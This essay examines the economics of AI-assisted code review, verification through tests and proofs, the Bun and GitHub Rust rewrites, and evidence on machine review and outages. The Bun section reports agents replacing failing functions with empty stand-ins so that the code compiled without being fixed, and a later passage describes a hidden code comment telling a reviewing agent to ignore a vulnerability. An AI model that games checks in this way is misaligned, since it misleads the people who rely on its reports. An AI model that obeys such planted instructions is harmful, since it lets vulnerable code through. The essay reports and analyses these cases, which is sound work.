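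A firm's bill also depends on how often it chooses to run reviews. Anthropic's service can review a pull request either once or every time the author uploads new commits. At $20 a review, reviewing all five uploads to a pull request would cost $100, twice as much as the human reviewer in the example.

Even so, an expensive review can be worth it when a defect would be costly. If a change has a 20 percent chance of containing a defect that would cost $5,000, a $20 review justifies its extra cost over a $3 one if its chance of catching the defect is only 1.7 percentage points higher. CRBugBench did not test Anthropic's service, so it is unclear whether that service catches enough additional defects to justify its price.

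Anthropic's figures for its code review service are encouraging, but the company sells the service. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after the company introduced it. Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect, but they may have ignored others, so the real rate of false alarms could be higher.

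The fee also varies with how maintainable the code is. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) ran 465 agent-written pull requests through four review agents and a fifth agent that fixes problems, using three models. They scored the affected files with CodeHealth, a measure of maintainability from 1 to 10. Among pull requests of the same size, the agents used 3.5 to 6.1 percent fewer tokens for each additional point, depending on the model. On lower-scoring code, the review agents took more steps but didn't write more comments.

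The link between messy code and expensive reviews disappeared once the researchers accounted for file size, so file length may explain it. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the measure, but the team registered its main analysis before it had the results.

A typical healthy file in the sample, with a score of 9.7, takes 22 to 35 percent fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one, with a score of 2.8. A proportional saving on a $3 review would be about $0.65 to $1.05. A shop that reviews 1,000 changes a month could then save at most about $1,000 a month by cleaning up all its code, enough to pay for roughly one day of an engineer's time.

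## Tests, specifications and proofs as cheaper checks

A firm can check code without reading it by running tests, comparing a new program with the one it replaces, or having a computer verify a mathematical proof that the code does what it should. In 2026, engineers replaced several large programs with versions that agents had written. They relied on tests and comparisons, and nobody read all of the new code. These checks are cheapest when someone has already defined correct behaviour precisely, which is more often true of a rewrite than of a new product.

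### What each check guarantees

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For the shop's checkout page, a test could place a $40 order with a $5 delivery fee and a $20 gift card, and fail unless the customer pays $25. A pass shows only that this case works. If the page has ten yes-or-no options, such as gift wrapping or express delivery, there are 1,024 combinations, and 50 tests cover at most 5 percent of them.

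If an older version of the program exists, engineers can give both versions the same inputs and look for differences in the outputs. Nobody has to work out the right answers by hand, but the old program's mistakes also count as right answers.

A specification describes what the software should do. If it is written in formal logic, an agent can try to prove that the code satisfies it, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. The proof then covers all 1,024 combinations.

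| Check | What it establishes | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | The right result in the cases tested | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| Comparison with an old program | The same result as before on the inputs tried | Whether the inputs are realistic and the old result was right |
| Specification in ordinary language | Nothing until someone checks the code against it | Whether it is right, and whether the code matches it |
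| Machine-checked proof | The stated property holds for every permitted input | Whether it is the right property |

Automatic checks cost money to build but little to run again. Suppose the shop spends $6,000 on checkout tests that save $20 of a reviewer's time per change. The savings cover that expense after 300 changes, which takes three months at 100 changes a month. If agents raise the number of changes by 36%, the average increase Chen and Stratton found, it takes just over two months.

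### How Bun checked a million new lines

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and it crashed and leaked memory. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated about 535,000 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it.

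The main check was Bun's existing test suite. The developers had written it in TypeScript, so it didn't need changes to test the Rust version. On Linux it makes nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new code only after the whole suite had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

Up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. When told to get the code to compile, the agents replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins, which passed the check without fixing the errors. Sumner tightened the review agents' instructions, and this stopped within a few hours.

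Sumner read the translation guide that the agents followed, checked that the review agents were catching real differences, and compared a lot of the old and new code side by side. Reading all of the million added lines, at an assumed 500 lines an hour, would take one person about 2,000 hours, or a working year. At $120 an hour, that would cost $240,000, more than the roughly $165,000 the agents cost at list prices.

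The rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, and the team has fixed them all. Most of these bugs came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a single line both carried out a step and checked the result. Rust leaves that kind of check out of the version users receive, so the step was left out too. In another, an agent left in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the limit.

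Nineteen is a low number for a change of this size, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. But Sumner counted in July, when the Rust version was already running inside Claude Code and was otherwise available only as a preview. The team had spent the eight weeks since the merge on further checks, which was longer than it took to write the code. These checks included 11 rounds of machine security review and constant fuzzing, which feeds a program generated inputs to see whether it fails.

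### GitHub's gradual replacement

GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent while people were using it. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. Toub (2026), the Microsoft engineer who led the work, argues in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size would have been unaffordable before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) estimates that it took about $120,000 in AI fees and roughly three weeks of Toub's time, not counting the hours colleagues spent on review.

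The team replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases during the migration. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes a combination of automated tests and human review across 128 pull requests. If those pull requests contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, compared with a median of 24 for a change at Google. Teammates reviewed the work, but Jovanović points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) that no one read all 800,000 lines.

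Bun switched to the new code all at once, so its tests had to catch nearly everything beforehand. GitHub released its new code gradually, so real use provided an additional check on a limited amount of code at a time. If something broke, the team had only a few components to investigate. Gradual replacement therefore requires less review, partly because a missed defect can do less damage.

### When the old program is the only full description

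Test suites are less useful when customers depend on behaviour that nobody wrote down. Anthropic had this problem with its Messages API, the service through which other programs reach Claude. According to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that verification then took months. The company checked the new API against the old one, and teams of agents found and fixed the differences. The new version uses 70 percent less processor time.

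Anthropic writes that many ambitious projects with Claude have relied on solutions being easier to check than to find, as in Sudoku. It argues that in a live system, producing the code can be easier than checking it.

*Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Claude Code add-on that automates much of this kind of comparison. The add-on runs the old and new programs on identical inputs, allows small stated differences in decimal results, and generates unusual test cases. It also plants defects to see whether the tests catch them. Its best verdict, "PROVEN", is much weaker than a mathematical proof because it covers only the inputs tried.

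Some researchers compare overall performance instead of individual outputs. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, had a language model translate Codex's command-line agent from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and used scores on public benchmarks to guide the corrections. Comparing scores allows a much freer rewrite, but two programs with the same score can differ in ways the benchmark doesn't measure.

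Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, warns that some requirements of older systems may exist only in people's memories or in what other teams' software depends on. Suppose the shop's warehouse relies on receiving a list of orders by six each morning. A new checkout system that produces an identical list at seven could pass every comparison with the old one and still delay the day's deliveries.

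### Code that passes its tests but should not be merged

Maintainers also reject changes for reasons that tests don't cover. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers to judge agents' solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bug reports. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human authors, had no chance to respond to comments.

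Tests can also reject correct solutions, as many of the SWE-bench Verified tests that OpenAI audited did. Models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on it.

Cognition, which makes coding agents, launched *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026 to grade changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison the following month, at 49.1 percent, so the strongest public models still fall short of a maintainer's standard about half the time on these tasks.

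This limits how far tests can replace human review. For example, a fix that copies the delivery-fee rule into a second place may pass every test. A firm can automatically enforce some rules about style and duplication, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the change fits how the team wants the code to develop.

### Agreeing on a specification first

In specification-led development, people concentrate on describing the software before an agent writes it. GitHub's Spec Kit, released in September 2025, starts from a description in ordinary language, checks it for consistency, divides the work into tasks and has an agent complete them. Another method, TDAD, turns descriptions of behaviour into tests. In trials in four subject areas, those tests caught 86 to 100 percent of planted defects.

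Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, discusses both methods and concludes from a review of 67 sources that specification discipline, not model capability, limits how dependable AI-assisted software can be. That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Farrag's own trial was a four-month pilot with three teams, presented as an illustration. Better models have also clearly improved at least one kind of check, machine review.

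Clear specifications probably help, since an agent can't satisfy a requirement it hasn't been given. But the share of planted defects that tests catch doesn't measure whether the specification is complete. If the specification leaves out that customers can combine two gift cards, the tests may catch every planted defect and still not cover that case.

### Reading a specification instead of the code

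Proofs could save reviewers much more time. Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, proposes that engineers stop reading agents' code and review only formal specifications, for example 25 lines instead of 5,000. The agent writes the code and the proof, and a proof checker rejects the change if any step fails. For the shop, one line of the specification might be

charge = goods + delivery fee − gift card, for every order

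The checker must itself be correct, but it is small and stays the same when the shop changes its code.

In a test that Hickey cites, having the agent specify and verify its own code raised the cost of all five Rust components. One cost 2.9 times as much as unverified code, and three cost less than 1.4 times as much. This was a small test of one model, but even the largest increase could be worth paying. If an agent writes 5,000 lines of code for $20, an increase that large would add $38. Reading those lines at 500 an hour would take ten hours and cost $1,200. Reviewing the specification would take longer than reviewing the code only if each line of the specification took 200 times as long to read as a line of code.

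Hickey estimates that the approach would cut the attention people give to review by more than 90 percent, but has not yet measured this. The approach also depends on the specification being right. The line above leaves out sales tax, so code that satisfies it would undercharge every customer who owes tax.

A specification can also be true but useless. If the agent adds a condition that no order can meet, such as a gift card worth both more than $50 and less than $20, any code will satisfy the specification. Hickey's design would therefore require an example that meets the conditions, and would check that planted bugs break the proof. A separate agent would derive examples from the original request and check that the specification implies them.

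Some properties are hard to state formally. Engineers can specify a limit on how many steps a search takes, but they have no formula for whether customers find the checkout page confusing. A proof also relies on assumptions about everything outside the code, such as how a payment company's servers respond when a connection fails.

Proofs take the least work when they concern properties that every program should have, because nobody needs to write a new specification for them. For example, Rust's compiler already guarantees that ordinary Rust code never uses memory after freeing it, whatever the input. About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines are still in blocks marked "unsafe", where the developers have to ensure this themselves.

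### Which software gets cheap checks first

Routine clean-up is among the easiest work to check. InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026) describes a system that has deleted more than 16,000 outdated feature flags, switches that turn parts of a program on or off. If a switch has been on for everyone for a year, the code for "off" never runs, so removing it should not change what users see. Uber's system repairs failed tests and validates each change independently, but the team that owns the code still reviews the change.

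Translations between programming languages come next, if the old program has thorough tests or can run beside the new one. Proofs should become affordable first for components with short, exact rules, such as payment calculations or programs that read a file format. Live systems full of undocumented behaviour will take longer. New products are harder still because, as Engineer's Codex argues, people often use trial and error to work out how an interface should feel or whether a function needs to exist.

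The work that is easiest to check is therefore often work that firms used to leave undone. Sumner estimates that rewriting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, but says the team would never have done it, so using agents didn't save three salaries. Bun got a faster and more stable program for $165,000 in AI fees, plus the time spent supervising and checking the agents. For a new feature, someone must first decide what counts as correct, and an automatic check doesn't reduce the work of making that decision.

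## What happens when machines do most of the reviewing

One software company told its engineers to double their output, and they did so in ten months. By then, machines were reviewing more of the company's changes than people were. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which is encouraging for machine review. But few reversals are weak evidence of good code, and the data doesn't include outages or customer complaints. The case for dropping human review is good for routine changes that are easy to undo, and much weaker for other changes.

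### A target of twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells online customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months by using AI. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code without limiting their use. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

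The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Staff turnover doesn't explain the rise, since the 246 developers active in both periods increased their output slightly more than the average.

To estimate AI's part in this, the researchers used difference-in-differences, with colleagues whose AI use stayed the same as the comparison group. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started, and rose further as that person accumulated AI-written code. At the level of use in April 2026, the two effects multiply to

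1.12 × 1.31 ≈ 1.46

The remaining factor of about 1.43 reached AI users and non-users at the same time, mostly in early 2026. Better models, machine reviewers or pressure from the target could all have contributed. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

Even 1.46 may be too high. Productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster, so their higher output may partly be a cause of their AI use rather than a result of it. When the researchers tracked developers month by month after adoption, they found output 1.2 to 1.4 times as high, depending on the method. The lower end is close to the 24 percent gain at Microsoft. The gain was 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones.

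### Whether developers gamed the target

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 percent, so splitting work into smaller pull requests is unlikely to explain why their number doubled. Some of the growth in size may be wordier code, because the number of files per pull request hardly changed.

Output changed by only about 10 percent at the June announcement, and most of the gain began when each developer adopted AI. If the target alone had caused the gain, everyone's output should have jumped after the announcement.

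At April 2026 usage, AI users opened 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, 2.1 times as many for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, so the extra pull requests were not mainly routine upkeep. These users were also active about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

These checks make large-scale gaming unlikely. They don't measure what the added code was worth, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

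### How the company kept up with review

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company coped mainly by having machines do more of the reviewing. The last two columns of the table apply the measured shares to that growth, starting from 100 pull requests.

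| Type of review | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, even though the share with comments nearly halved. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. A reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment, but reviewers probably read less carefully as they approved more.

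Careful human review took longer in 2026 than before the surge. Before the surge, nine in ten pull requests with written human comments were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The overall delay fell in 2026 because fewer changes went through this kind of review. Late in the period, the company also began to let machine reviewers approve some changes.

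### What flat reverts and follow-up fixes would miss

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests, and a developer's own share of reverts did not rise after they adopted AI.

Developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of an AI-written pull request than after others, and about five points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, so the extra fixes are also little cause for concern.

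Both measures miss some problems. Suppose a change to the shop's refund page overpays a few customers each week, an accountant notices four months later, and another engineer corrects it with a new pull request. The records show no revert, and the follow-up check misses the fix because it covers only changes by the same author within a week or two. If people read less code, they may also find fewer mistakes to reverse.

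The growth in bug fixes is a possible warning sign. Before the target, about 14 percent of pull requests were bug fixes. If fixes grew 2.6-fold while the total grew 1.8-fold, their share rose to about 20 percent. AI tools write titles that are easier to classify, which probably accounts for some of the rise. The rest could come from clearing a backlog of old bugs or from repairing new ones, and the researchers had no issue-tracker data to distinguish the two. Their results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but not against a slow decline.

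### Why this company differs from the typical firm

In Chen and Stratton's data, reviewers at the average firm spent longer on each change and sent more changes back after the firm adopted agents. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review became less common and, on average, less thorough.

The most likely reason is the volume of changes. Pull requests rose by about a third at the typical firm, and reviewers could handle that by working through a longer queue. A team that can review 10 changes a day and receives 5 has capacity to spare. But if its capacity grows 1.5 times and the number it receives grows 3.1 times, it can review 15 a day and receives 15.5. The queue then keeps growing unless people spend less time on each change or skip some.

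The company also had more machine reviewers, with bots writing about half of its review comments, compared with 23 percent in the Jellyfish data. A target based on merged pull requests also gives everyone a reason to approve. The data cover only one company, so they can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

When people at this company reviewed AI-written changes, the process looked more like review at other firms. Compared with the same developer's other pull requests in the same month, AI-written ones took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the decision and drew 9 percent more human comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of correction. Some firms in Chen and Stratton's average may well have made the same shift to machine review.

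### Reverts and maintenance in open-source projects

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed agents' pull requests in popular GitHub projects for 90 days after they were merged. The code dates from December 2024 to July 2025.

| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
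| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code. The data don't quite establish this, because developers may give different agents different kinds of work. The human sample also comes from 810 projects that contain only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. Many of the Codex changes must therefore come from other projects, which may revert code less often regardless of who wrote it.

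Agents' code was also less likely than people's to contain a pattern that suggests a security weakness, such as a password written into the program (2.9 percent compared with 4.6 percent). Claude Code's rate was higher, at 9.5 percent, but its median pull request was more than nine times as long as a person's, which gives such patterns more chances to occur.

Studies of maintainability are less favourable. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with similar projects that did not. The study measured quality with a program that scans code for likely problems and scores how hard its logic is to follow. Warnings rose 30 percent and complexity rose 42 percent, and both stayed high after the initial burst of extra code ended.

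Most of that increase reflects the projects' growth, since more code means more warnings and more logic to follow. When the researchers held project size and pace of development constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9 percent. Complexity slowed later work, but they estimate it would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain in speed. They think many developers simply stopped using Cursor.

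Three of the same researchers applied this method to asynchronous agents in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026). They found that complexity rose by about 35 percent and warnings by about 18 percent. Output hardly grew in projects that had already used AI in their code editors, so growth in output can't explain the added complexity there. But complexity in those projects was already unusually high two months before the first agent-written pull request, so agents may have continued a trend that something else had started.

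These findings are compatible with flat revert rates. A duplicated delivery-fee rule, for example, breaks nothing at first, so nobody reverts it.

### Outages and new approval rules

Few public reports tie a specific outage to AI-written code. The best-known dispute concerns Amazon, whose retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that an internal document had listed changes made with generative AI as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages.

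Amazon disputes this. It says only one incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon is right, reviewing AI-written code more carefully would not have prevented any of the outages.

The two sides also disagree about Amazon's response. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that a senior vice president planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says it introduced no such rule. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that the same executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. After a separate disruption, Amazon's cloud division made a colleague's review mandatory before anyone gets access to live systems, according to The Stack, but denied that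 AI had caused the problem.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81 percent of 300 engineering leaders surveyed at large American and British companies had seen an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, which sells debugging software, commissioned the survey. The figure is weak evidence about risk, because large companies have incidents anyway and most of them now use AI for much of their code. A more useful study would compare the number of incidents per change with and without AI.

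The outages of November 2026 are also weak evidence about AI-written code. Roda, in *When nobody checks the work*, notes that nobody has linked the failures at Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration to AI. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports an indirect link for some other outages that month, which happened because companies were hurrying to install fixes for security flaws that AI had found.

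The Microsoft failure shows why short follow-up periods can mislead. According to the company's early account, an upgrade introduced a fault that stayed dormant until a later change exposed it. A 14-day check on the upgrade could easily have missed the fault.

### The argument that human review is obsolete

Monperrus argues that requiring a person to review agents' code gives firms a false sense of safety. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing an error that is almost impossible to spot by reading. A reviewer with a long queue sees tidy code and passing tests and approves the change.

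Monperrus argues that as machine reviewers improve, an hour of a person's time catches too few extra defects to be worth its cost, and that faster agents make human review even less effective because the queue gets longer and people read less carefully. Monperrus would have a separate agent review each routine change and call in a person only when that agent is unsure or the change is risky.

The company studied by He and colleagues offers some support for reducing human review. About half of its pull requests already received a human approval without a comment, and reverts didn't rise as human review declined. If many of those approvals involved little reading, dropping them would save time and lose almost nothing. Engineers could spend that time on the few changes where a mistake would do serious damage.

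The claim that human review has become a formality is less convincing for most firms. Chen and Stratton found that reviewers nearly doubled the share of changes they sent back while bug reports stayed flat, so the reviewers were evidently still reading the code.

### Shared blind spots

Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook the same kinds of mistakes when it reviews code as when it writes it. For example, suppose an agent leaves defects in 20 of 100 changes and a machine reviewer catches 70 percent of them, so six get through. If half of the defects come from a misunderstanding that the agent and the reviewer share, and the reviewer catches only 30 percent of those but still 70 percent of the rest, ten get through.

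Monperrus proposes having several different models review the code and requiring them to agree. This should help, but different models can still make the same mistake, as they did with the misleading description in CRBugBench. A person who knows how the business works is a more independent check, if they actually read the code.

Attackers can also manipulate machine reviewers, for example by hiding an instruction in a code comment that tells the reviewing agent to ignore a vulnerability. Monperrus concedes that no complete defence against this exists, which is a good reason to keep human review for code from strangers.

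### Understanding and responsibility

When an agent writes a change and a machine approves it, the first person to read the code may be an engineer responding to an outage. In the Undo survey, leaders reported that 35 percent of AI-generated code reached live systems before their teams fully understood it. They also said their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code.

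Monperrus replies that an agent can explain any piece of code on demand, often better than a busy colleague. Such explanations are probably enough for many repairs, but they help less when engineers need to notice that a proposed feature conflicts with how the system works, because engineers have to know something is wrong before they can ask about it. Monperrus accepts that informal conversations between colleagues would suffer, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace them.

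When a machine approves a change, it can be unclear who is responsible, because laws and company rules are usually written for decisions made by a named person. GeekWire notes that many outlets treated the dispute over Amazon's cloud outages as an example of this uncertainty. A firm could make the team that runs a service answerable for every change to it, whether a person or a machine approved it. That would be more honest than asking for a signature from someone who hasn't read the code, but the team would need the power to block changes it considers unsafe.

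The two sides disagree less than the title *The End of Code Review* suggests, since Monperrus would still have people approve risky changes and new designs. Some engineers who want to rethink review are also cautious about the timing. For example, Majors (2026), in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, rejects the idea that teams should now stop reviewing code and release it unread. The remaining dispute is mostly about which changes count as routine, and firms often learn that a change was risky only after it has failed.

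A firm could test this by randomly sending some of its low-risk changes to machine review alone and counting the incidents that follow. If 1 percent of changes normally cause an incident, the firm would need roughly 7,700 changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 1.5 percent. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could collect enough in a few months if most of its changes were low-risk. Tracking the incidents would take longer, because some faults stay hidden until a later change exposes them.

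## How far cheaper review would speed up development

Faster review could nearly triple the amount of software that firms finish in 2031, according to a simulation in the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper. Woodruff reports that output rises 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises 341.4 percent if review speeds up as fast as coding does. The larger figure is probably too high for most firms, because deciding what to build, releasing it and finding users would also start to limit their output.

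### What drives the gap

In the model by Chen and Stratton, AI changes both how much code engineers produce and how good their drafts are, so a larger number of weaker drafts can pile up at review. Woodruff doesn't give the growth rates behind the simulation, but the results suggest them. Output can level off only if review has nearly stopped improving, so "current pace" probably means reviewers get through about as much work per hour as they do now. In the faster scenario, if output grows in step with coding and review, both become about 4.4 times as productive in five years, a gain of 35 percent a year.

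A simple calculation comes close to both results. It takes the formula that Demirer and colleagues use for how much of a coding gain reaches the next stage, keeps their estimates, and lets review improve as well:

output = [0.75·*c*^−3 + 0.25·*r*^−3]^(−1/3)

Here *c* is the productivity of coding and *r* the productivity of review, both as multiples of today's. The table sets *c* at 4.4.

| Productivity of review in 2031 | Rise in output |
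|---|---|
| Same as today | 57% |
| 1.5 times | 129% |
| 2 times | 192% |
| 3 times | 282% |
| 4.4 times | 341% |

The 57 percent is almost the same as Chen and Stratton's figure. The match may be a coincidence, since the formula comes from a different model and different data. In the table, doubling review productivity would close nearly half of the gap between the two scenarios, so review is worth improving even if it doesn't keep up with coding.

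The result for unchanged review depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code makes up for a shortage of review. The calculation uses 0.25. At 0.5, output would rise by 138 percent without any improvement in review, while the result for the faster scenario would stay the same. The 0.25 estimate relies on line counts that also rose steeply among people who adopted tools without AI, so slow review may limit output much less than it does in the simulation.

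### Whether review can speed up that much

For review to become 4.4 times as productive, the colleague who spends 15 minutes reviewing the checkout fix would have to finish in less than three and a half minutes. Alternatively, people could leave 77 percent of comparable changes to machines and review the rest as carefully as before. At the company with the target of doubling output, about a third of pull requests already had no human review in April 2026, up from 11 percent.

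AI has improved fast enough to make this conceivable. Monperrus notes that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs, rose from under 2 percent to over 70 percent in about two years. SWE-bench measures writing code, but the CRBugBench results show that machine reviewers have also improved quickly.

AI review tools have not yet made review faster at the average firm. Woodruff reports that 79.1 percent of the firms in the Jellyfish data have adopted them, but people still do most of the reviewing, and approval takes longer than before. One reason may be that the tools are used too late in the process. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) reports that developers complained to Newman and colleagues about the number of pull requests and about authors who don't read their own code. The remedies the developers rated most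 helpful all come before a human reviewer opens the pull request.

Those ratings are opinions, and the study didn't test whether such habits shorten the queue. The habits probably would, since each change a reviewer sends back needs a second reading. Woodruff similarly advises authors to generate half as much code, limit the size of each change and review the generated code themselves first.

Firms can also make review look faster without improving it. Woodruff's examples are approving more changes automatically, letting one model approve another's work, and setting targets for the time to merge. Approval times would fall just as they would with better tests, but the additional defects that reached production might not be noticed until months later. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, 47 percent of respondents said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code those same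 agents wrote. This costs little, but an agent reviewing its own code is likely to miss the same errors it missed when writing it.

### Work before and after review

Suppose the online shop wants to offer monthly deliveries. Its team spends two weeks deciding how subscriptions should work, two weeks writing the code, one week reviewing it, and one week testing everything together and releasing it. If writing and review both become 4.4 times as fast, the feature takes about 3.7 weeks instead of six. A team that builds one feature at a time could then finish 63 percent more features, far short of 341 percent. Even if writing and review took no time, the team could only double its output.

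The times are invented, but the other steps are real constraints. Jellyfish lists requirements gathering, design decisions, testing, deployment and coordination between teams among the limits on delivery. In Madrona's survey, 57 percent of respondents said bottlenecks had moved to the review queue, and 49 percent said they had moved to unclear requirements. With only 49 respondents, that difference is about four people.

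Some of this work may get easier as models improve. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people have to complete because AI isn't good at them. Preparing a release is often one of these tasks. But the shop's finance and warehouse managers have to agree between themselves on when to charge subscribers, and an agent can do little more than prepare the options.

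Evidence on the steps after review is thin. NetForemost's *The bottleneck didn't disappear it just changed its address* cites a 2026 report by CircleCI, which sells automated building and testing. Average throughput, the amount of work passing through the system, rose 59 percent in a year, but the median team's throughput fell 7 percent on the main branch, which holds the code that goes to customers. A few very active teams can raise an average without affecting the median, so the typical team may not have written 59 percent more code. The fall on the main branch could also come from slow review rather than the steps after it, since code normally has to pass review to reach that branch.

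Cheap code also lets teams build something before deciding whether they want it. NetForemost cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers in which code churn, the amount of code that teams rewrite or delete, was 861 percent higher under heavy AI adoption. Some of that is probably waste, and some is experiments that used to be too expensive. In both cases, somebody may have reviewed code that the team then threw away. A team can save that effort by trying a rough version before asking for a full review.

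### New apps without more users

To see whether people use the extra software, Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data from four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store for browser add-ons, and SourceForge, which hosts mainly open-source programs. They recorded when each application first appeared and measured its use by the number of ratings or downloads.

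Growth in the number of new applications has accelerated sharply on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store since mid-2025. The number rose more mildly on Google Play and hardly changed on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, so about the same number of early users is spread across more new products.

Demirer and colleagues suggest that the additional applications may be low quality, or that people may need more time to discover and adopt them. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. A growing share of new applications end up with few or no users, which fits both.

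Demirer and colleagues cite a precedent for low quality. Reimers and Waldfogel found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined. Following the applications for longer would help to settle whether they are poor or users are slow to discover them. Applications launched since mid-2025 should gain more users in their second half-year than older ones did at the same age if discovery is slow, but not if the applications are poor.

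People could also benefit without using more software in total, for example by switching from a general recipe app to one designed for diabetics. But if such switching were common, more of the new applications should have found at least a small audience, and fewer did.

These results cover little of the software that most professional engineers work on. The data leave out programs that companies build for themselves or sell to other companies, and the count of new applications excludes improvements to existing ones. If the online shop builds a better stock-control system, its warehouse staff will use it because their employer tells them to. Limited attention therefore constrains new consumer apps more than it constrains business software.

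### What agent-written code costs

Agents' computing fees are still small compared with engineers' pay, but they have risen quickly. At the company that aimed to double output, He and colleagues found that spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same months, so Claude Code spending per pull request rose roughly twelvefold, from about $1.60 to $19.

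Part of this increase came from developers changing tools. The company stopped using Cursor in February 2026, and the dollar figures leave out its spending on Cursor. The starting figure was therefore too low, and total AI spending per pull request probably rose less than twelvefold.

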